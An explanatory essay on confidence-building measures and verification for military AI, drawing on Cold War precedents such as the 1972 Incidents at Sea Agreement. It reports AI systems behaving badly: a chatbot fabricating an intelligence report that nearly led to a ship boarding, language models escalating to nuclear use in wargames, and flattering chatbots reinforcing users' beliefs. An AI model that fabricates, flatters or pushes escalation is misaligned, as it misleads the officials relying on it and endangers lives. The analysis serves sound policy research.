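# Confidence-building measures for military AI without full inspection

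## What are confidence-building measures, and which dangers of military AI are they meant to reduce?

A confidence-building measure is a step states take to inform, warn or reassure each other, to lower the risk of unintended war without limiting how many weapons they hold. The practice took shape during the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that war between them remained possible, and both wanted to make sure it did not start by accident. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. In 1975 the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, meeting in Helsinki, made such steps a formal category of diplomacy.

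Since about 2020, researchers have proposed similar steps for military AI, which includes software for steering drones, picking out targets, sorting intelligence and advising commanders. This software is awkward for diplomats because a rival's satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how a targeting program will respond to something its designers did not foresee.

### What separates these measures from arms control and from verification

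In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe confidence-building measures as actions that states take alone, in pairs or in groups to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. A government acting alone can, for example, publish its rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for other states to agree.

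Under arms control, by contrast, states agree not to research, build, field or use a weapon, or some feature or application of it. The practical difference is how much a state loses if the other side cheats. A state that scraps a class of weapon may lose a war if its rival secretly keeps one, while a state that gives notice of an exercise loses very little if its rival does not. CNAS makes this point about a possible code of conduct for military AI: a country that cut its own programmes because it trusted others to follow the code would be exposed if they cheated, so states may prefer something looser.

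Some confidence-building measures are hard to separate from arms control. Horowitz and Scharre count agreed no-go areas for autonomous systems as confidence-building measures, but a promise to keep a weapon out of a stretch of sea is also a promise about its use, which their own definition treats as arms control. Most proposed measures are clearly confidence-building measures, and the doubtful cases are mostly limits on where or when forces may operate.

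Verification means checking independently whether a state does what it said it would do, and a confidence-building measure can work with or without it. If a government announces that 20,000 troops will exercise near a border in May, its neighbour can roughly check the claim by counting tents in satellite images. Outsiders have nothing similar to count when the same government announces that a person approves every strike its drones carry out. CNAS notes that as military power shifts into software, governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength, which would raise the risk of miscalculation. It also allows that AI may make intelligence services so much better at reading a rival's forces that some conflicts never start. The paper offers no evidence to settle which effect will be stronger.

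The measures under discussion for military AI fall into five kinds:

- Rules of conduct govern how ships, aircraft and other forces behave when they meet a rival's.
- Through advance notice and data exchange, states tell each other beforehand about exercises, deployments and some facts about their forces.
- Hotlines give leaders or commanders a ready channel for asking what just happened and explaining what they did.
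- Shared norms are common standards of practice, such as how thoroughly a military should test an AI system before fielding it.
- In a declaration, a government states publicly what it will or will not do, for example that a person will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An older scheme by the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, which CNAS adopts, covers four areas, namely information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Comparing it with the five kinds above shows what is missing when rivals keep their systems closed. They can't use inspections and observers, so they have to rely on the other measures.

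Confidence-building measures have a mixed record outside the Cold War. Several border agreements between India and China did not prevent their troops from fighting in the Himalayas in 2020. CNAS nonetheless credits the agreements with probably lowering the death toll, because both sides generally kept to the ban on firearms in the 1996 and 2005 accords. That is a plausible guess from one case, and it suggests that such measures can realistically aim to keep clashes small even when they fail to prevent them. Talks on cyber weapons went worse, as governments could not agree on basic definitions and some did not want to limit their own options. Both problems also exist for military AI.

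### A malfunction taken for an attack

Suppose an autonomous patrol boat fires on another country's ship and damages it. The ship's captain, and soon a head of government, must decide whether someone ordered the shot. It may have been a warning, the start of an attack or a software fault, and each calls for a different response.

Soldiers have always done things their governments did not order, as CNAS acknowledges, but autonomous systems make the problem worse, partly because they can act in unwanted ways without malfunctioning. A system may follow its programming exactly in a situation nobody foresaw and do something no commander would have wanted a person to do in its place. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a human crew, who can interpret an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" as events unfold. They wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI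 could not follow such broad guidance. That description is now out of date, since language models routinely act on loosely worded instructions, but a weaker form of the worry remains. Acting sensibly on vague orders most of the time offers little assurance in a standoff, and the other side has no way of knowing how good the system's judgement is.

The other danger is that the owner may be unable to call the machine back. Militaries want autonomy partly so that a drone can carry on when its radio link fails or an enemy jams it, but a drone in that state cannot receive an order to stop when the crisis ends. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had made peace, because the news had not yet crossed the ocean. An autonomous fleet out of contact could likewise keep fighting after a peace agreement.

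A drone that strays over a border can raise suspicion and stir up the public even if no one is killed, and drones have already played a part in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. Machine learning adds another source of error because it needs many examples, and there are almost no examples of the events that matter most to a military, such as the first minutes of a nuclear attack.

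### Decisions too fast for people to intervene

The second danger can arise even when every system works correctly. If one side's machines react in seconds, the other side's officers are at a disadvantage when they stop to think, so each military has a reason to hand more decisions to machines even if it would rather not. Chinese writers have called the end point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Both terms mean fighting too fast for people to follow. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how his country should respond if its competitors' machines decided faster, even if they decided badly.

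Most of this debate concerns weapons, but CNAS points out that the same pressure applies to decision-support systems, software that analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. An officer with thirty seconds to accept or reject a recommendation has only formal control over the decision. Even simple trading algorithms have interacted in complex ways in financial markets, which is a warning for military systems.

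No two great powers with military AI have fought each other, so researchers have used wargames to study what might happen. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, had expert players act out a Pacific crisis that set China against the United States and its allies, in a future where all sides had autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to inadvertent escalation during play. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which is troubling because an opponent cannot see that setting. The evidence is thin because it comes from one game in which people imagined how the machines would behave, and Wong and colleagues called the work exploratory. The game shows how speed could cause escalation, but not how likely that is.

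Later researchers could use real models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models released in 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out strategic attack was rare. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to stronger threats more often than to concessions.

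The 95% figure has been widely repeated but deserves some caution. All the games began with leaders already in a nuclear crisis and included nuclear use as an available move, so the figure reflects that design as much as the models. The games also do not show what human players would have done in the same position, and no government is known to let a chatbot make such decisions. They do point to a more limited risk in the real world. If leaders on both sides ask similar software for advice in a crisis, the advice may lean toward pressing on, and a signal that one side means as reassurance may not calm the other.

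### False information produced by AI

Automation bias is the human habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre devoted a paragraph to this danger in early-warning systems, which had a history of false alarms long before anyone added AI. By 2026, a case of it had occurred.

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

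Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of how the error spread. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest. An analyst in the special operations command gave it to a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials treated it like any other report. Shortly before the planned boarding, some of them read it more closely, learned that AI had helped to write it, and found the mistake.

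The second use of AI may have mattered more than the first. Readers are inclined to ask follow-up questions about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but when the same answer appears in the usual format, with the usual headings, they give it the same authority as other documents in that format.

Hindustan Times and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* say two of CNN's sources reported that armed personnel were getting ready to board the Chinese ship, while Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes this to all four. All three accounts say military aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Which chatbot it was matters less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are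 not necessarily very different from commercial products. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The headline claim that the report "almost started a war" is one unnamed person's judgement. The public record supports the claims that the report was false and that preparations to act on it were advanced, but how China would have reacted to a boarding is unknown.

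Officials told CNN that the conditions behind the error are common. Different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for checking what the tools produce. Several sources said that younger analysts trust the tools more readily, and Outlook India reported that one source knew of AI fabricating information elsewhere in the intelligence services. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is adopting AI faster. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 aims to give roughly three million military and civilian staff access to AI.

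Experiments with ordinary users support the same conclusion. Wharton researchers found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know them to be wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender" (reported in Defense One, 2026). A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's flattering manner gives people false confidence in what they already believe. Neither result comes from intelligence analysts, who are trained to doubt sources and have supervisors who ask questions, though the doubt that stopped the boarding came late.

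People made every decision in this story, from questioning the chatbot to ordering the stand-down, so a pledge of human control over military force would have changed nothing. The other kinds of measure would not have caught the mistake either, because it began and ended inside one government. If the boarding had gone ahead, a working line to Beijing, such as the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026, might have helped contain the result. American officials could also have asked Beijing about the cargo beforehand, but if they believed the ship carried nuclear parts, they would have had little reason to believe the answer.

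Some grave errors in that war had causes other than AI. In late February a US missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children, at a time when American forces were using AI to select targets at scale, reportedly for the first time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. Investigators needed time to learn this even with full access, and a foreign government watching from outside could not have told a software error from a human one, or either from a deliberate strike.

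### How the proposals developed

The political scientists Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney made the first sustained case for applying Cold War tools to these problems in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argued that states cannot be sure how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it, and that talking to each other may teach them sooner and with less harm than fighting would. They expected the old measures to fail unless governments adapted them to present conditions. Part of their premise has since weakened, because the war with Iran has supplied combat experience. But most of that experience went to one side, and China and Russia cannot see the lessons that the United States drew from it.

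In 2021, CNAS added a list of possible measures, with the drawbacks of each. Some concern only the setting for talks. Meetings between academics from rival countries, known as Track II, commit no government to anything, which makes them safe but limits their usefulness. Direct talks between militaries would let one side ask how a drone will behave before it arrives in contested waters, but they are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest. A written code of conduct might signal shared understanding, but discussions of it might split into competing forums, as happened with cyber. Published principles help officials inside a ministry who want to insist on safety, but they are unconvincing when a state openly acts against them. The US Defense Department had adopted principles of this kind in early 2020. More specific measures cover testing standards, rules for autonomous craft, markings that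 show how autonomous a vehicle is, and nuclear operations. Horowitz and Scharre presented all of these as subjects for research and did not advocate any single measure.

Work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) shifted attention from the United States, Russia and China to governments that will buy military AI without building it, and that have as much to lose from a neighbour's malfunctioning drone. Ioana Puscas's 2022 framing paper for UNIDIR reviewed earlier confidence-building measures and the features of AI that make those measures hard to transfer. A 2024 UNIDIR study examined what states might pursue multilaterally.

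In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought companies into the discussion through a workshop. The proceedings, by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, list six measures for large general-purpose models: crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, public documentation of models and systems, labels and watermarks that show where content came from, joint attack-testing and tabletop exercises, and sharing of datasets and evaluations. Private developers could carry out several of these without a treaty. The labels look more useful now than they did in 2023. The report on the Chinese ship reached commanders with no indication that a chatbot had done the analysis, and officials stopped the operation only after they found out.

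Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) sorted areas of safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by how far joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner openings to do harm. They judged verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. The paper covers AI safety in general, and militaries have more to hide than university laboratories. Even so, its test suits military proposals well because it begins with what a state would give away by taking part, the issue that stalls most talks between rivals.

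## Why do states refuse to have their military AI inspected?

A leading explanation of why rivals so rarely limit their weapons also centers on what a state reveals by cooperating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that an agreement would save both sides money they now spend on an arms race. With enough inspectors in enough places, each side would catch any violation early and would hardly need to trust the other. They argue that states still seldom agree to this because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that tours a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help its own side attack the base.

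### When a deal is possible

One model of arms control has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it and could respond with war or its own arms build-up. A deal must provide enough transparency that the watcher is likely to detect cheating, and likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile. It must also preserve enough security that the watcher would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns from its access. Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough transparency without inspectors. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if some level of access would both reassure the watcher and be safe for the other state to allow.

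The transparency requirement can be written as a short inequality. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater stands to lose, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The model assumes that success also comes to light, because a state with a new weapon wants its rival to know. The bracket therefore gives the total chance of losing the deal.

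The faster a state can build a forbidden weapon, the better the other side must be at detecting the work, as some invented numbers show. Let S be 10, G be 20 and k be 0.5. A battleship takes years to build, so let p be 0.1. The watcher then needs only about a 6% chance per period of spotting the work, which spies and newspapers can provide. If a state could finish forbidden software quickly, with p at 0.5, the watcher would need a 90% chance. That value of p is extreme, since Coe and Vaynman assume modest progress in any one period, but faster work still requires a higher chance of detection. Outside observation detects next to nothing about software, so the watcher can approach 90% only with access to the system itself. If that much access also shows how to defeat the system, no level of access satisfies both states.

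The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, states fail to reach agreements because of what else inspectors would learn, since inspections could always overcome distrust alone.

### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspection. Britain was among those that refused inspection, because its ministers feared it would reveal how little Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A military likewise has reason to refuse inspection whether its AI works well or badly.

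Refusing inspection is weak evidence that a state is cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this interpretation contributed to the 2003 war.

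The superpowers understood early that inspection could expose military secrets. A 1951 CIA report noted that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Moscow rejected the proposal, known as Open Skies, as espionage.

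States have not always refused inspection outright. By early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the episode to show that no instrument could settle how much checking was enough. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had to decide how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos from above, and the arms limits of 1972 relied on them instead of on-site inspections.

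The Soviet Union first accepted inspections of military activities on its own soil without a right of refusal in the Stockholm Document of 1986, which allowed up to three a year. Its successor, the Vienna Document, continued the arrangement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further because it covered missiles on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States had demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because it would let Soviet inspectors into American factories. In the second round, negotiators agreed to give inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles built there.

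Coe and Vaynman present this as an example of their theory: disclosure became less harmful, and a deal followed. The case fits, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and had other reasons to want a treaty, so it can't show how much the sensor contributed. Moscow's reassessment was also partly about domestic politics. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength.

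That acceptance has not lasted either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty and the later Open Skies Treaty among agreements since abandoned. Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine.

### A technology that looks the same in civilian use

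The sensor at the factory gate worked because a banned missile differed physically from a permitted one. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have since asked which technologies offer such a difference. They apply two tests, which Daley also applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look harder when distinguishability is low, and whatever they look at will reveal other secrets when integration is high.

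Missile silos are easy to recognise and do one job, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe sorted two dozen weapon technologies by how hard it is to tell their military and civilian uses apart and by how widespread they are. They found that arms control had failed for nearly all of those that were both hard to distinguish and widespread, including drones and cyber weapons. The exception was the ban on biological weapons, which still has no standing verification system.

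Much military AI fails both tests. Software that finds trucks in satellite images is much the same whether an insurer or an artillery unit uses it. It is unclear, for example, which kind of chatbot was behind the false report about the Chinese ship. Military AI can also be highly integrated, because one general-purpose model may write logistics memos, summarise intercepts and help to plan strikes. An inspector who examined the model's role in planning strikes would learn about its other uses too.

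Daley makes an exception for the large data centres that train the most advanced models. They use a lot of power, depend on a narrow supply of chips and are hard to hide, so the difficulty of inspecting them falls somewhere between that of a silo and that of a fermenter. But a monitor who measured how such a centre used its chips would also learn how fast the country could mobilise computing power and which sites did secret work.

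### What an inspector would have to see

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "smart" weapon may look exactly like a "dumb" one. Its sensors may be visible, but the algorithm that uses them is not. If the owner of an armed patrol boat promised that it would never fire without a person's approval, an inspector testing that promise would need to examine several things, each of which would be useful to an enemy.

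A model consists of its code and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. An inspector given both for an armed autonomous boat could run the model thousands of times to see when it tries to fire. The inspector's own navy could do the same, and could take its time searching for a paint pattern or radar echo that makes the boat mistake a warship for a trawler. It could also copy the model and use it. The weights are probably the most damaging thing to hand over, because their owner cannot get them back.

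The training data would show whether the boat's AI was trained on situations like those it will meet. It would also show which foreign ships the owner had recorded, from what distance and with which sensors, and therefore which ships the owner had never got close to.

An inspector would also need the settings and instructions that govern the model's behavior in service, since the same weights can run a boat whether or not it must get permission before acting. These settings might include how close an unknown vessel can come before the boat raises an alarm, and a rival captain who knew that distance could stop just outside it.

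The deployment setting includes where the boat operates, what feeds it information, and who supervises it over which radio link. These details determine whether human approval is a real check, because an officer in charge of two hundred boats probably can't consider each request the way an officer in charge of two can. An enemy who learned them would also know which link to jam.

States might allow a more limited inspection, in which testers question a model and record its answers without seeing how its makers built it. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, think this could make disclosure easier, since even allies hesitate to reveal the architecture behind a military capability. They concede that such tests give only a partial view, because no team has time to try everything a very large model might do. A rival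 could also learn about the model from its answers, though less than from its weights.

### Why a clean result expires

If a state allowed a full inspection and the inspectors found nothing wrong, their finding would apply only to the version they saw. Lamberth and Scharre stress how easily a state could update the software after the inspectors leave. A new missile plant takes years to build, while a crew could load a different model in hours. Even militaries that don't intend to cheat have to keep changing their software as opponents change their jamming and camouflage, so a promise to freeze it would be hard to keep.

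Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. Inspectors could install devices that report any change to the software, but a routine improvement just before a conflict might then set off an alarm and persuade other states that the owner was breaking the agreement, which is the kind of misreading the measure is meant to prevent. Engineers could instead fix the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, but this would give up much of what makes software useful. Without a solution like these, they consider inspection a weak option.

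Even unchanged software may behave differently in a new setting. CNAS observes that AI systems can beat people in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, and self-driving cars have had fatal accidents in situations a human driver would have handled easily. Trials in calm water off a patrol boat's home port are little guide to how it will act in fog among foreign fishing boats. Inspectors could ask for trials in those conditions too, but only if they knew where the owner planned to send the boat.

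*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly concludes that agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely because verifying them would remain "daunting even with highly intrusive inspections".

### Whether shielded checks could change the answer

The INF sensor suggests that inspectors may not need to see everything if engineers can design a check that reveals one fact and hides the rest. *AI Verification*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes one such design. Inspectors would examine only "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that release a weapon. On the patrol boat, they could check, without seeing the model's weights, whether the software has any way to fire the gun. The method suits weapons better than decision-support systems, where a person fires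 on a program's recommendation. Such a system would pass the inspection even if the officer approved every recommendation without reading it.

The most detailed recent proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses the AI chips in its data centres. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. In one version, the owner declares what its chips have computed. A separate computer that both sides trust then repeats part of the work to see whether the results match, and power readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. The rival would learn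 whether the declaration was true but would not receive the model.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, which is encouraging, but their study is a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. They also expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The scheme covers both the training and the mass deployment of models, but only where thousands of chips run for months. It would miss a model small enough to steer a drone, or a larger one that a headquarters runs on a handful of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the best technical checks are not yet feasible and suggest that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. That may be sound engineering, but it would require states to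 admit the inspectors they were trying to avoid.

Better monitoring tools won't necessarily make states more willing to accept inspection, because they also make spying easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued about small satellites and AI. Daley argues that even a bare record of compliance, collected monthly and combined with satellite images and hiring data, may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state must also consider what a rival could infer from the stored records with future software. So it restricts the data, which leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. Daley proposes letting the inspected state audit what the monitors collected and kept. He cites tests in which researchers measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but acknowledges that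 these results are far from showing protection against a hostile government.

Experience with nuclear inspections partly supports the optimists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, the United States and Russia learned from more than thirty years of on-site inspections how to admit visitors while protecting secrets, and both accepted procedures under New START that they would probably have refused earlier. But experts spent two decades designing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and it only had to detect explosions, which, unlike AI, do not change from year to year. Checks that protect secrets seem most likely to come first to large data centres, which rivals can already see from above. They are much less likely for the software aboard ships, aircraft and drones, because an inspector cannot be sure that a ship at sea is running the program that passed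 the test.

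## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and how have its successors fared?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 (INCSEA) avoided the dispute over inspection because it regulated behaviour that the other side could already see. It set rules for how American and Soviet captains and pilots should act when they met, and neither navy had to board the other's ships to check compliance.

### Collisions and mock attacks before 1972

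The deadliest clashes of the early Cold War happened in the air, as American aircraft flew "ferret" missions to find out what the Soviet military was developing. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) quotes the historian David Winkler, who writes that more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died in these encounters between 1945 and 1960. Air incidents dropped sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working.

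Trouble at sea grew in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet navy, until then a coastal force, expanded rapidly and began to operate far from home, often close to American ships. Pilots made low passes over the other side's ships, captains deliberately bumped hulls ("shouldering"), and both navies practised attacks on each other. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters, according to Bogart's review of the same title.

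*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) singles out two incidents. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights off the carrier USS Hornet. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Besides accidents, such encounters risked someone opening fire, because a captain who saw a bomber coming in low had little time to decide whether it was attacking or rehearsing.

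The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

During the negotiations, Moscow wanted the agreement to state how close a ship or aircraft could come, while the US Navy wanted only general rules of conduct. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes that a deal was possible only because the Soviets gave way after being promised that the two sides could return to the question of distance, which they never settled.

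### What the agreement requires

Article II requires commanders to follow the letter and spirit of the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Those rules did not fully account for ships that trail and watch other ships, and no recognised rules covered encounters between military aircraft and ships. Articles III and IV fill these gaps.

Under Article III, ships operating near each other must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations or get in the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow and observe another, but it must keep a safe distance and not endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges. Article IV bars pilots from simulating attacks, performing aerobatics over ships or dropping anything hazardous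 near them.

Ships in sight of each other must also signal what they are doing. In 1974 the two navies added a table of their own signals to the international code. Under the U.S. Navy instruction *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an officer first sends a signal group meaning that the next signals come from the local code, then sends the message by flag, flashing light or radio. Officers may also use clear English over the radio.

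Under Article VI, each side issues a public warning, usually three to five days ahead, before any action that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies pass information about incidents through naval attachés at their embassies, and delegations meet once a year to review the record. The first meeting, in May 1973, produced a protocol that forbids simulated attacks on civilian ships as well. The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction also lists bans on harmful lasers and deliberate interference with communications.

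Under the instruction, a ship reports a suspected breach at once, so that naval headquarters can raise it with the Russian attaché while it is fresh. In the instruction's words, these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", and protests must go through diplomatic channels. Within fifteen working days the ship sends a full account with a chronology, charts and pictures. Ships must also write a report when the Russians accuse them of a breach. Video is by far the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the ship's own deck in the foreground for perspective. Including the other ship's wake helps to show how it got there. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are less useful. The details of an incident normally stay unclassified.

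### Did the agreement cause the fall in incidents?

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from a hundred a year to forty. He takes both numbers from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral who favoured a similar deal with China. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, also says that incidents "dropped off substantially" over the first decade, but gives no yearly counts. John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that incidents were well below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s. All three sources are American, and none gives the frequency of encounters between the two navies, so these figures can't show whether encounters became safer or only rarer.

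A change in deployments could therefore explain some of the fall. Moss reports that Winkler's causes of the incidents include the growth of the Soviet fleet and the American war in Vietnam, which brought ships of both navies close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, as the count was dropping, but the Soviet fleet did not shrink. Satellites are a weaker explanation because the drop in air incidents they helped cause came years before 1972.

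Détente, the easing of US-Soviet relations in the 1970s, may also help explain the agreement's success. It overlapped with the agreement's first years, including its one big early test, the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during the war, supporting opposing sides. Pedrozo says there were no serious incidents and partly credits the agreement. The two governments also had strong reasons of their own to avoid a clash that month.

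The years after détente collapsed are a better test of the agreement. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the following spring an American landing ship, the USS Harlan County, went to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six breaches of the agreement by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April 1980, and two more before the end of the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked the Pentagon out of it. Cifrino argued that postponement would let the Soviets claim that the Americans had broken the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress for breaches. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the Harlan County incidents,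 but skipped the lavish entertainment. The Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The episode counts partly against the agreement, since eight alleged breaches in one month suggest that bad relations did affect conduct at sea. But the reviews continued through the early 1980s and had identifiable effects. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman's praise is more persuasive because he served a president who had little regard for détente.

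Later in 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and its navy then obstructed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The Americans protested through the agreement's channel. According to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, they told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and the harassment ended. At the next review the Soviet delegation was conciliatory. These cases are better evidence for the agreement than the totals, because in each one a specific practice ended after a specific complaint.

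### Where the rules ran out

In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The Americans were exercising innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's territorial waters without threatening it, and the two governments disagreed about how far that right extended. INCSEA was of little use because it applied only outside territorial waters. Better signalling could not have prevented the collisions either, since each captain understood what the other was doing. Afterwards the two governments addressed the dispute by negotiating a common interpretation of the law on innocent passage.

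Russian conduct since the 2014 crisis over Ukraine has exposed a different weakness. In April 2016 two Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017 another flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at an altitude of 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane, or within five feet according to some reports. Winkler wrote in 2016 that such episodes were "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. Moss took them more seriously, partly because American commanders are obliged to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and the rules do not specify when a fast, low pass counts as hostile intent.

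Because radar and satellite positioning make distance easy to measure, Moss suggested going back to fixed limits, which Russian officials still wanted. A fixed limit would settle many arguments about whether a pass was a breach, but it might also encourage pilots to fly right up to it. It would not have helped against a pilot under orders to intimidate.

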